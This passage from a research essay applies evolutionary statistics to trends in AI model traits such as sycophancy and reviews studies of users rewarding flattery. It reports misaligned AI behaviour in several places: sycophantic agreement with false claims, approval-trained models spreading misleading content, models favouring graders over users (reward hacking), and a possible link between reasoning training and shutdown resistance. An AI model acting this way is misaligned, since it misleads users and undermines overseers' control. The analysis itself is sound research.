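Paleontologists have a similar problem when they measure a trait, such as tooth size, in fossils of successive ages. *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Hunt, 2006) describes such a series by the average change from one sample to the next, which determines its direction, and the variance of those changes, which determines how erratically it moves. Applied to model versions, this approach gives three possibilities.

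- **No lasting change.** Each version's score varies around a fixed level, so a fall usually follows an unusually high score.
- **Random walk.** Each version starts from its predecessor's score and moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero. Nothing pulls the score back, so it can wander a long way.
- **Directional walk.** Each version again starts from its predecessor's score, but the average step is above or below zero.

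In a random walk, the variance of the total change is the number of steps times the variance of one step. If each step has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the total change has a standard deviation of about 18 points after five steps and 36 points after 20.

A single drop in score between versions doesn't refute an upward trend. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) distinguishes directional change from steady change and points out that a weak but persistent pressure produces many reversals. If scores rose by an average of 3 points per version, with a standard deviation of 8, about 35% of versions would score lower than their predecessors.

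A long rise doesn't prove a trend either. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) simulated a directional walk of 1,000 steps whose total change had an expected value of 100 units and a standard deviation of 100 units. Two runs of the process produced apparent trends in opposite directions.

The choice of statistical model can change the conclusion. Suppose six successive versions of an AI model agree with 20, 21, 35, 31, 35 and 50% of users' false claims. An ordinary regression gives a rise of 5.4 points per version, with a p-value of 0.01. It assumes that each version's distance from the trend line is independent of the others, which is reasonable if the developer trains every version afresh. But if each version inherits its predecessor's behavior, the jump from 21 to 35% carries over into all the later versions, and the regression counts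 that one jump as four separate pieces of evidence. Testing whether the average of the five changes between consecutive versions differs from zero avoids this problem. The average change is 6 points, but the p-value is 0.18.

Hunt compares the models with the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which scores how well each model fits the data and subtracts a penalty for each number estimated. In short series, the penalty is too small. By a rough calculation, AIC would rank a directional walk above a random walk in about 23% of series made of five random steps. A standard correction for small samples reduces this to about 3%.

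Clear direction can be rare, even in series that researchers thought worth studying. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that Hunt later fitted the three models to 251 fossil series and found that directional change was the best explanation for 5% of them. More sensitive methods raised the figure to 13%. These rates are a reason to start by assuming a random walk, although they don't carry over to language models, which people change on purpose.

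### How large a trend must be

To reject a random walk at the usual 5% level, the average step must exceed:

t × s / √n

Here n is the number of steps, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier from a statistical table that is larger for short series. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the thresholds are:

| Versions | Steps | t | Average step needed | Total change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
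| 6 | 5 | 2.78 | 9.9 points | 50 points |
| 11 | 10 | 2.26 | 5.7 points | 57 points |
| 21 | 20 | 2.09 | 3.7 points | 75 points |

Across six versions, a trait would have to rise from, say, 20% to 70% before the trend became significant. With more versions, a smaller average change per version can be significant, but the total change has to be larger because a random walk also tends to move further from its starting point over more steps.

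If the true average step were at the 9.9-point threshold, a test on five steps would detect the trend only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true average step would have to be about 13.5 points, or about 67 points over all five steps.

The 8-point figure is an assumption, and real steps can vary far more. Claude Opus's refusals of harmless biology prompts rose by 0.4 points in one release and by 43 in the next. A jump that large makes the standard deviation so large that no average step in a short series would be significant. It is better to report such a change as a jump between two versions than as part of a trend.

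Testing every minor snapshot helps less than observing the lineage for longer. Suppose a researcher divides the same period into 20 steps instead of five. If the trait drifts randomly at the same rate, the change per step has a standard deviation of 4 points rather than 8. The total change needed to distinguish a trend from random change falls from 50 points to 37, and only because the researcher can estimate the standard deviation more precisely.

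Release dates are also irregular, and random change can move a trait further in a year than in a month. The fossil study *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* handles much more uneven gaps with continuous-time versions of these statistical models. For AI model releases, the simplest adjustment is to make the variance of each step proportional to the time between the two dates.

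Measurement error makes the steps look more erratic than they are. *Supplemental Material for Hunt and Carrano (2010)* gives the expected variance of an observed step as the variance of the true step plus the sampling variance of the difference between the two scores. Ergon found that these two variances are hard to separate when the series is short and the measurements are poor. In simulations with ten samples and realistic errors, Hunt's method gave an impossible negative step variance about 40% of the time. Its slopes were sometimes 50% higher or lower than those from generalized least squares, a form of regression that allows for unequal precision and for correlation between samples.

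Ergon recommends generalized least squares, but that method also needs a value for the step variance. In all four of Ergon's real fossil series, the estimate was negative and Ergon set it to zero. The analysis then assumes a straight line plus measurement error, which excludes a random walk and may make a trend look too certain. AI researchers have an advantage over paleontologists because they can reduce measurement error by running more prompts. Thousands of responses help with this, even though they don't add versions.

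### A model for many versions and developers

When a data set covers several developers, a mixed model can estimate the trend while allowing for the main sources of variation:

score = prompt effect + slope × release date + developer effect + version effect + error

- The prompt effect allows some prompts to invite more of the trait than others.
- The slope is the average change per year, which is what the researcher wants to know.
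- The developer effect allows one company's models to score higher than another's throughout.
- The version effect is how far a particular version sits above or below the trend for reasons that affect all its responses, such as an unusual training recipe.
- The error is what remains, including the randomness of individual answers.

The model is called "mixed" because it estimates the slope as a single fixed number but treats the prompts, developers and versions as samples from wider groups. For yes-or-no scores, researchers usually apply the same formula to the log odds of the trait rather than to the percentage.

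Leaving out the version effect repeats the error of counting responses. Suppose a researcher tests 12 versions spread evenly over three years, with 10,000 independent responses from each, and finds a rise of 1 point a year. If the versions vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the slope is about 2.5 points a year, so the rise could easily be chance. Without the version effect, the standard error would reflect only the randomness of the responses. For a trait that appears in about half of them, it would be 0.15 points a year, and the same rise would look far too large to be chance.

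A market average can rise because the companies with the most sycophantic models start releasing more of them, even if no company's models have become more sycophantic. The developer effect keeps researchers from mistaking this for a trend within companies. Biologists have had to make a similar distinction for human brain size. According to Ben‐Dor and Barkai, one analysis attributed 64 to 88% of the increase to change within lineages rather than to the turnover of species. Where there are enough versions, researchers should also let the slope differ between developers, so that opposite trends don't cancel out.

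### Why related versions are not independent

Versions can resemble each other because they share training data, because one learned from another's outputs (distillation), or because developers built both from the same earlier model. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) illustrates the problem with an imaginary study of brain and body size in eight species. If the species were independent, a regression would have six degrees of freedom, which is the eight data points minus the two numbers that define a line. If they are four pairs of close relatives, the figure is closer to two. Eight language models would raise the same problem if four developers had each trained two of them, one large and one small, on the same data.

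Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20. Brain and body size are unrelated within each group, yet a regression on all 40 species shows a significant relationship, because a line can always connect two group averages. The same error could occur in a study of 40 models if half descended from Llama and half from Qwen, and one family happened to be both wordier and more sycophantic.

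Rank-based tests, like the one Keough used, give little more protection. In Felsenstein's example, a rank correlation was still close to significant. Choosing models at random from the two families wouldn't help either, since they would still come from only two families.

Felsenstein proposed analyzing the differences between relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference within any other pair. To test whether wordiness goes with sycophancy, a researcher could check whether the wordier model in each pair is also more sycophantic. Comparing the averages of pairs, and then of larger groups, gives the remaining independent differences. Eight species yield seven in total, and the researcher divides each by its expected standard deviation.

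A mixed model can use the same idea. Hunt and Carrano explain that when a trait follows a random walk, the covariance between two related species equals the step variance times the length of their shared history. If two AI models developed together for two years and separately for one, their expected correlation is 2/3. A plain developer effect would treat every pair of models from one company as equally close. *Computational Typology* (2025) criticizes studies of human languages that use only a family-level effect for similarly ignoring the structure inside each family.

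These methods need a family tree, which developers seldom publish. Researchers can partly reconstruct one from how models behave. *PhyloLM* (2024) applied tools from genetics to Mistral models whose relationships the company had disclosed, and recovered the correct tree for the five that had no descendants in the set. However, the tree-drawing method wrongly places ancestors in the set, such as Mistral 7B, at the tips of branches. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree of model families without using release dates and generally recovered the order in which they appeared, such as Llama 2 before Llama 3.

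A tree based on behavior could group models together because they had similar training goals, even if they don't share an ancestor. It also can't properly represent a model with two parents, such as one built on one company's base model and trained on another's outputs. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with several plausible trees and avoid building a tree from the same answers they use to score the trait.

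Felsenstein allowed an exception for traits that adjust almost at once to present conditions, because ancestry has no lasting effect on them. Sycophancy might come close to this if each new training recipe erased whatever the model inherited. Researchers who assume this should say so, and could test it by checking whether sister versions are more alike than unrelated versions with similar recipes.

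### What a flat result rules out

Failing to find a trend is not the same as showing there isn't one. Conlon and Schwardmann's estimate from the 102-model survey, −0.24 percentage points a year, had a p-value of 0.766. That places it about 0.3 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.81. The 95% confidence interval is then:

−0.24 ± 1.96 × 0.81, or about −1.8 to +1.3 points a year

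The survey is therefore compatible with a slow rise of up to about 3.6 points between the start of 2024 and September 2026. It is evidence against a large rise, such as the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the share of supporting arguments from 61.9% to 77.3%. The comparison is rough because those figures cover whole conversations, while the survey scored only first replies.

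If the calculation behind the p-value treated related models as independent, the interval is too narrow. For example, if the 102 models were 34 groups of three, with each group released together and nearly identical in sycophancy, the standard error would grow by a factor of √3 and the interval would run from about −3.0 to +2.5 points a year.

A flat result from a short series rules out far less. For the six invented versions that went from 20 to 50%, the interval for the average step runs from −4 to +16 points, so a finding of "no significant trend" would be compatible with a steep rise. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a change would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it. The published figures from the 102-model survey, for example, exclude a rise of 2 points a year but not a rise of 1 point a year.

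### Tests borrowed from genetics

Geneticists have developed tests of whether a gene variant spread through selection or by chance. The frequency increment test, which Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, introduced, rescales each change in the variant's share of the population:

rescaled change = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2 × v₁ × (1 − v₁) × (t₂ − t₁))

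Here v₁ and v₂ are the shares at times t₁ and t₂. Chance moves a share less when it is close to 0% or 100%, and more when a long time passes between measurements. Over one unit of time, a rise from 10% to 15% gives a rescaled change of 0.118, while a rise from 50% to 55% gives 0.071. If only chance is changing the shares, the rescaled changes should average about zero, which an ordinary t-test can check.

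The test needs at least three time points, because a single change doesn't show how much the changes vary. Feder and colleagues devised it after finding that an earlier test, which compared models with and without selection, gave too many false positives. The earlier test's p-values are accurate only for series much longer than those in genetics, which often have fewer than ten time points.

*Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) applied the increment test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", using American texts from 1810 to 2009. It found evidence of selection for six verbs, four of which were moving toward the irregular form. The estimated false-discovery rate was 30%, so about two of the six were probably false alarms. Chance was enough to explain the change in most verbs, but Newberry and colleagues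 stress that this doesn't rule out weak selection.

They also showed that random change can look directional when researchers group the data into a few periods. Grouping has the same effect on the invented series of six versions. Averaging its scores in pairs gives 20.5%, 33% and 42.5%, which is almost a straight line, and lowers the p-value for the average step from 0.18 to 0.09, although the underlying data haven't changed.

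In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) reran the verb study with 13 ways of grouping the years. Under most groupings, the test still flagged three to seven verbs as under selection, but not always the same ones. Four verbs (light, smell, sneak and wake) were flagged under most groupings, about ten never came close, and the result for the rest depended on the grouping. The test also assumes that the rescaled changes follow a normal distribution, which held in only 63% of the analyses. Karjus and colleagues conclude that the test may be adequate for general tendencies across many series, but that researchers should be careful with any single one. That caution applies to claims about one developer's models, which usually rest on a single series.

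A later method avoids some of these problems. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) estimates the strength of selection and the amount of random fluctuation together, using an approximation that stays accurate when a form is very rare or nearly universal. It also dates past Spanish spelling reforms from changes in the strength of selection. A similar analysis might show when a developer changed its launch gates, if the series contained enough versions before and after the change.

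These tests suit market shares better than trait scores. For example, researchers could apply them to the share of chatbot conversations that go to highly sycophantic models. A trait score, such as the rate at which one model agrees with false claims, is not a share of a population, and there is no particular reason to expect random changes in training to follow the genetic formula.

*Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino, 2013) points out that the increment test also assumes a constant population size and no sampling noise. To address this, the paper uses other genes, thought to be free of selection, to measure how much chance alone changes allele frequencies in the same population. AI researchers could likewise score several traits that nobody seems likely to select for, such as a preference for one of two equivalent spellings, and check whether sycophancy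 changes more consistently than those traits do. This comparison would be weaker than the neutral condition in the simulated market, because any of those traits might be linked to one that developers do select for.

These tests can rule out chance, but they can't distinguish selection in the sense used here from a consistent change in training. Newberry and colleagues count any bias in copying as selection, and the estimate by Guerrero Montero and colleagues combines every factor that pushes consistently in one direction.

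### Many traits and many choices

Testing more traits raises the chance of finding a trend that isn't real. Measuring four traits in five ways each gives 20 tests. If there are no real trends and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant.

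Suppose the p-values for four traits are 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Bonferroni's limit is 0.0125 for each, so only the smallest passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Keough applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to eight main tests, and the main findings still passed. But the procedure corrects only for the number of tests. If each p-value is too small because the analysis treated responses instead of versions as the independent samples, the corrected results will be wrong too.

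Researchers could also have run more tests than their paper reports. They might have grouped versions by quarter or by generation, included or left out small models, or started the series a year later. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, limits this freedom. Conlon and Schwardmann preregistered their experiment on human decisions. A plan for studying a series of model versions should name the versions or the rule for choosing them, the prompts, the judge, the unit of analysis, the grouping, the statistical model, the smallest change that matters and the correction for multiple tests.

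Researchers often know the scores of past versions before they write such a plan, so the most convincing predictions concern versions that don't exist yet. A prediction about the average change per release, registered along with the number of releases needed to test it, is better than a prediction that each of the next five releases will score higher than the one before. Chance would produce five increases in a row only about 3% of the time, but a real trend would often fail to produce them too. If scores rose by an average of 3 points per release, and the changes had a standard deviation of 8 points, all five would be increases only 11% of the time.

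## Whether users and markets reward the trait

Even a trend too large to be chance is evidence of selection only if versions with more of the trait do better than versions with less. Experiments suggest that users reward sycophancy up to roughly the level current models already have, and that adding more gains little or nothing. These experiments used chatbots that researchers had modified, not real release candidates.

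### Estimating the reward

The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced a regression in 1983 that estimates how strongly selection favors a trait. Adapted to model versions, it looks like this:

relative success = a + b × z + c × z² + d × capability + e × price + error

As in the Price equation, success is relative to the average of all versions. It could mean votes won against rivals, the share of users who return the following week, or market share. The trait score, z, is in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient b is the reward for a little more of the trait at the average level, and c describes how that reward changes at higher levels. (Lande and Arnold's own coefficient for the squared term, γ, is twice c.)

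If c is negative, the curve bends downward and peaks at z = −b / (2c). With b = 0.10 and c = −0.05, success peaks one standard deviation above the average, so users favor a middle level. With c = −0.01, the peak would be five standard deviations above the average. No version is likely to be that extreme, so in practice success would keep rising with the trait.

The regression should include capability and price because users may choose a sycophantic version for other reasons. Suppose sycophancy itself has no effect on success but has a correlation of 0.5 with capability, and each standard deviation of capability raises relative success by 0.20. Then b is zero, yet the versions that succeed are still 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 standard deviations more sycophantic than average. Researchers should report both figures, because the total of 0.10 predicts whether selection will raise sycophancy, while b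 shows whether selection would still favor sycophancy if developers could make capable models that were no more sycophantic than others.

Market data rarely allow a reliable estimate of how a trait affects demand. Newer versions tend to be more capable, so a regression on a dozen versions can hardly separate the effect of capability from the effect of a trait that also changed over time. Market share also depends on which version a developer makes the default, since many users never choose one. Experiments avoid most of these problems by giving the same model different instructions and randomly assigning people to the resulting chatbots.

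### Two experiments with opposite results

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found in three experiments that users reward sycophancy. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. In the other two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more willing to return to the chatbot, by 13% in the live conversations. Agreement seems to explain both results, because giving the replies a warmer, more human tone had no significant effect on either measure.

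Conlon and Schwardmann found that users slightly penalized the trait. Their 1,510 participants discussed decisions with either a standard chatbot or one instructed to build their confidence in the choice they were leaning toward. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The researchers honored that choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer truthfully.

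The more sycophantic chatbots scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose them again (the average was 65%). The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points, so there may have been no difference, but an increase of even one point is unlikely.

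The instruction also changed the quality of the advice. The more sycophantic chatbots mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so participants may have disliked the missing information rather than the flattery. Training a model to be more sycophantic might not reduce the quality of its advice in the same way.

Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. Participants didn't know which model they had used, but they chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, nearly four times the effect of the sycophancy instruction. A newer model could therefore be noticeably more sycophantic than users want and still win an A/B test because it is better in other ways.

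The two experiments may disagree because they started from different levels of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' conduct about as often as leading commercial models did. Their other chatbot did so less often, according to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot resembled commercial models, and their modified one was more sycophantic than any of the 102 they surveyed. Both results make sense if users would miss the validation they get now but don't want more.

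An experiment in which people chose among three chatbots supports the first part of this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each briefly discussed a personal problem with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen version had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. The researchers had a second model remove validating language from the neutral version's replies, which made it less sycophantic than ordinary GPT-4o. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have preferred the sycophantic version to the default.

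### A peak or a plateau?

In the most direct test, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, softly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default 60%, the soft version 45% and the strong version 9%. About 50 people then discussed three policy questions with each version.

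Participants were 0.64 points more satisfied with the default than with the objective version on a five-point scale. They also found the default more respectful and trustworthy. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default on any of these ratings.

| Experiment | Less sycophantic chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Users' response to more sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's conduct | Similar to commercial models | 13% more willing to return |
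| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Instructed to agree | 54.6% chose it from three |
| Naveed and Fain | Instructed to be objective | Default model | Satisfaction 0.64 points higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Default model | Softly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to commercial models | Instructed to build confidence | Chosen again 1.5 points less often |

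Together, the experiments show that users' approval rises with sycophancy up to about the current level. Stabilizing selection would also require approval to fall beyond that level, which the experiments don't establish. With 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could not have detected a decline as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found.

A squared term would not be enough to show a peak either, because a curve that rises and then levels off can also produce a negative c. Compared with the objective version, satisfaction was 0.64 points higher for the default, 0.47 for the soft version and 0.52 for the strong one. If the four levels are evenly spaced, the best-fitting parabola has a negative c and peaks almost exactly at the soft version, even though satisfaction was lower there than for the default or strong versions. Researchers should therefore also test whether success declines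 from the middle level to the highest.

If user preference peaks at some level of sycophancy, versions that go past it should lose users, and selection should push the trait back down over many releases. If preference levels off instead, a change in training could make models much more sycophantic without driving users away, so selection would not reverse it. The April 2025 A/B test fits neither pattern well, because users preferred a more sycophantic version to one that was already somewhat sycophantic. But the more sycophantic version also had other improvements, which may have been what users liked.

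The results may also conflict because the conversations covered different subjects. Cheng and colleagues asked about personal conflicts, where people may want support, while many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were financial, and some had a correct answer. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so the objective version may have received lower ratings because of how it disagreed. An experiment could separate these explanations by testing several levels of sycophancy on both personal and financial questions, with the same tone throughout.

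### Rewards that change with time

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer peak for a related trait, relationship-seeking, in which a model expresses emotion, talks about itself and acts as if it cares about its bond with the user. The researchers produced five levels of the trait in Llama 3.1 70B by adjusting the network's internal activity. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions every weekday and rated each conversation.

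Participants found moderately relationship-seeking versions of the model the most likeable and engaging, and ratings dropped at the most intense level. In the regression, the trait had a positive coefficient and its square had a negative one. Relationship-seeking did not affect how helpful participants found the model.

The reward also shrank with use. In the first session, relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement, out of 100, than versions that avoided relationships, but by the twentieth they scored 4 points higher. A developer that ran an A/B test for only a few days would overestimate how much long-term users liked the trait.

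As the weeks passed, the trait's effect on ratings faded, but participants became sadder about ending their conversations, especially those talking to relationship-seeking versions. A developer that chose versions by how sorry users were to lose them could therefore keep favoring the trait.

Sycophancy may keep its appeal over repeated conversations. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people had 12 conversations with the same chatbot. People who used a sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people who used a neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood.

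Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was at 0.28 on the scale of their experiment, where 0 is unmodified Llama and 1 is the most relationship-seeking version. Models have moved toward the moderate levels that participants liked. Selection by users would produce this pattern, but so would training on users' ratings.

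### Leaderboards as a filter

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, also show developers what people prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the site.

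How much a trait rises when a developer keeps only the top scorer depends on two numbers:

expected excess of the trait = i × r

Here i is how far above average the best candidate is expected to score, and r is the correlation between the score and the trait. Both i and the excess are in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, i is about 2.0 for 27 candidates. With a correlation of 0.3, the chosen variant would have 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 standard deviations more of the trait than the average candidate. For example, if the candidates agreed with 14% of false claims on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the chosen one would be expected to agree with 16.4%.

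Testing more variants has diminishing returns. The best of five candidates has an expected excess of 0.35 standard deviations, and going from five candidates to 27 less than doubles that. The correlation matters more, and the value of 0.3 used here is only an assumption.

Luck in the scores weakens the effect. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, they scored 1,052 and 1,069. If chance accounted for half of the variance in scores, a trait that correlated at 0.3 with a variant's true popularity would correlate at only 0.21 with its measured score. The highest-scoring of 27 variants would then exceed the average on the trait by 0.42 standard deviations instead of 0.6.

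*Personality and Persuasion*, from One Useful Thing, describes a leaderboard vote in which a flattering style beat accuracy. The prompt asked for a riddle whose answer was 3.145. One of Meta's private variants of Llama 4 Maverick praised the request and wrote a long reply full of emoji, with a riddle that made no sense. The voter preferred it to a plain but correct answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is only one vote, so it proves little.

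The Maverick model that Meta released to the public answered the same request very differently. Success on a leaderboard changes later versions only if the winning variant becomes the product or a template for its successors, and this variant may have become neither. The effect could be greater at companies that release the variant they tested. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often have several candidates of similar quality and may choose which to release based on a clear leaderboard lead.

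### When harmful behavior comes with approval

An audience can also reward behavior that it would reject if it knew the facts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people choosing between them. One method trained the model on the messages that most of this audience preferred, and a second also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

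Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with the second method. The same training raised Qwen's win rate against its original version from 50% to 57.5%.

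Most of the absolute changes were small. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, for example, rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In their summary, El and Zou describe this as a 14% rise that accompanied a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. They tested the gain in popularity with real people only for Llama's sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained model's version in 56% of comparisons.

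The experiment can't fully separate the effect of approval from that of further training. With the first method, Qwen's sales pitches became hardly any more popular, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much harmful content increases without selection for approval. El and Zou trained the model on selected messages, which is closer to using approval as a reward than to choosing between finished versions. Their results are still relevant to launch gates because they suggest that the more popular of two messages is somewhat more likely to be misleading, so a gate that measured only popularity could favor misleading versions.

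### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also help a version stay available longer by objecting to its removal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, some under the slogan "#keep4o", and described the change as losing a friend or a creative partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later said that some of them had wanted more time to adapt and preferred the older model's warmth and conversational style.

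The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's appeal, because free users could not choose it and subscribers had to switch to it from the default. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people.

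User attachment clearly helped keep GPT-4o in service in August 2025, but average preference did not. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which model they were using, preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. A small group of committed users can therefore keep a version in service even when most people would choose its successor. This may be partly because attachment can grow while enjoyment falls, as it did among Kirk and colleagues' participants.

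It is less clear which trait the campaign rewarded. Users praised GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative work, and few would have said they wanted a sycophantic model. But Ibrahim and two colleagues found that training models to be warmer can make them more sycophantic, so rewarding warmth could increase sycophancy as a correlated response.

The campaign may also have influenced later models. OpenAI said feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If so, some of what users liked about GPT-4o reached its successors through retraining rather than selection.

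## Separating selection from changed training recipes

A trait that users reward may rise across releases without selection having caused it, because a changed training recipe can produce the same scores in the released versions as selection would. Trait scores for rejected candidates would best separate the two causes, but developers have kept those scores private.

### What else changes between versions

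A new version usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. The table lists seven changes that could alter a trait even if the developer never chose between candidates.

| Change | How it could move a trait |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Newer web text contains more chatbot answers, which may pass on their flattery, and more accounts of published safety tests, which may teach a model how to respond to them |
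| Model size | Larger models tend to be more persuasive; the effect on sycophancy is less clear |
| Reasoning training | A model that reasons better may give up fewer correct answers, but one trained to persist with long tasks may resist shutdown more |
| Reward signals | User approval favors flattery, while signals for correctness favor honest answers |
| Written behavior policies | A rule against flattery should reduce sycophancy, and a rule to answer more requests should reduce refusals |
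| Correction after a scandal | The criticized trait falls, sometimes too far |
| Distillation | The model becomes more like the rival whose answers it learned from, in whichever direction that is |

Reward signals and written policies are the easiest parts of a training recipe to mistake for selection, because a developer may keep them for many releases and they shift traits in the same direction each time. Pretraining data and model size tend to change with a new generation, so their effects are more likely to appear as jumps.

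A trait can rise steadily even if the reward signals stay the same. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI finding that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor their graders' preferences over users' instructions. If each version receives more reinforcement learning than the last, that tendency could grow from release to release.

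Written policies influence behavior less than they may appear to. OpenAI says its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. Product features can also matter. In some cases OpenAI saw a user's saved memories make sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these things changed. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 on disclosing how it acquired training data. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partner companies and its own users.

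### Why deliberate correction is the hardest case

Most of the changes in the table affect only the candidates, but a correction after a scandal often changes the launch gate at the same time and in the same direction. After a scandal about flattery, for example, a developer might retrain the model to flatter less, which is transmission change, and also reject candidates that flatter too much, which is selection.

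After April 2025, OpenAI changed both how it trained models and how it selected them for release. It trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score, and it committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B results looked good. Sycophancy then fell, as we would expect from either change.

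Rejection and retraining can also be steps in a single process. Suppose the current version agrees with 14% of users' false claims. A candidate scores 18% and fails the launch gate, so the developer retrains it and releases the retrained model, which scores 11%. If both models count as candidates, their average is 14.5%, so retraining added 0.5 points and selection removed 3.5. If only the second counts, retraining removed 3 points and selection had no effect. Both calculations give the correct total, a drop of 3 points.

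Researchers therefore need to set a rule in advance for what counts as a candidate. Including every model that reached the gate seems the better choice, since the gate stopped the 18% version.

A gate can also lower a trait without rejecting anything. If engineers know that a sycophantic candidate will fail, they may train against sycophancy until every candidate passes. The selection differential would then be zero, even though the gate caused the drop in sycophancy.

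### Directed change on Hugging Face

The effects of developers' choices can closely resemble those of selection, as a study of lineages among publicly shared models shows. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Many developers there fine-tune each other's models and record which one they started from, so the researchers could draw family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. They treated each model's documentation and metadata, such as its license, languages and task, as inherited traits.

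Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Purely random changes would produce the opposite. Suppose each child's score on some trait equals its parent's score, plus a shift d that all the children share, plus a random change with a standard deviation of s. Then:

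average squared difference between parent and child = d² + s²

average squared difference between two siblings = 2 × s²

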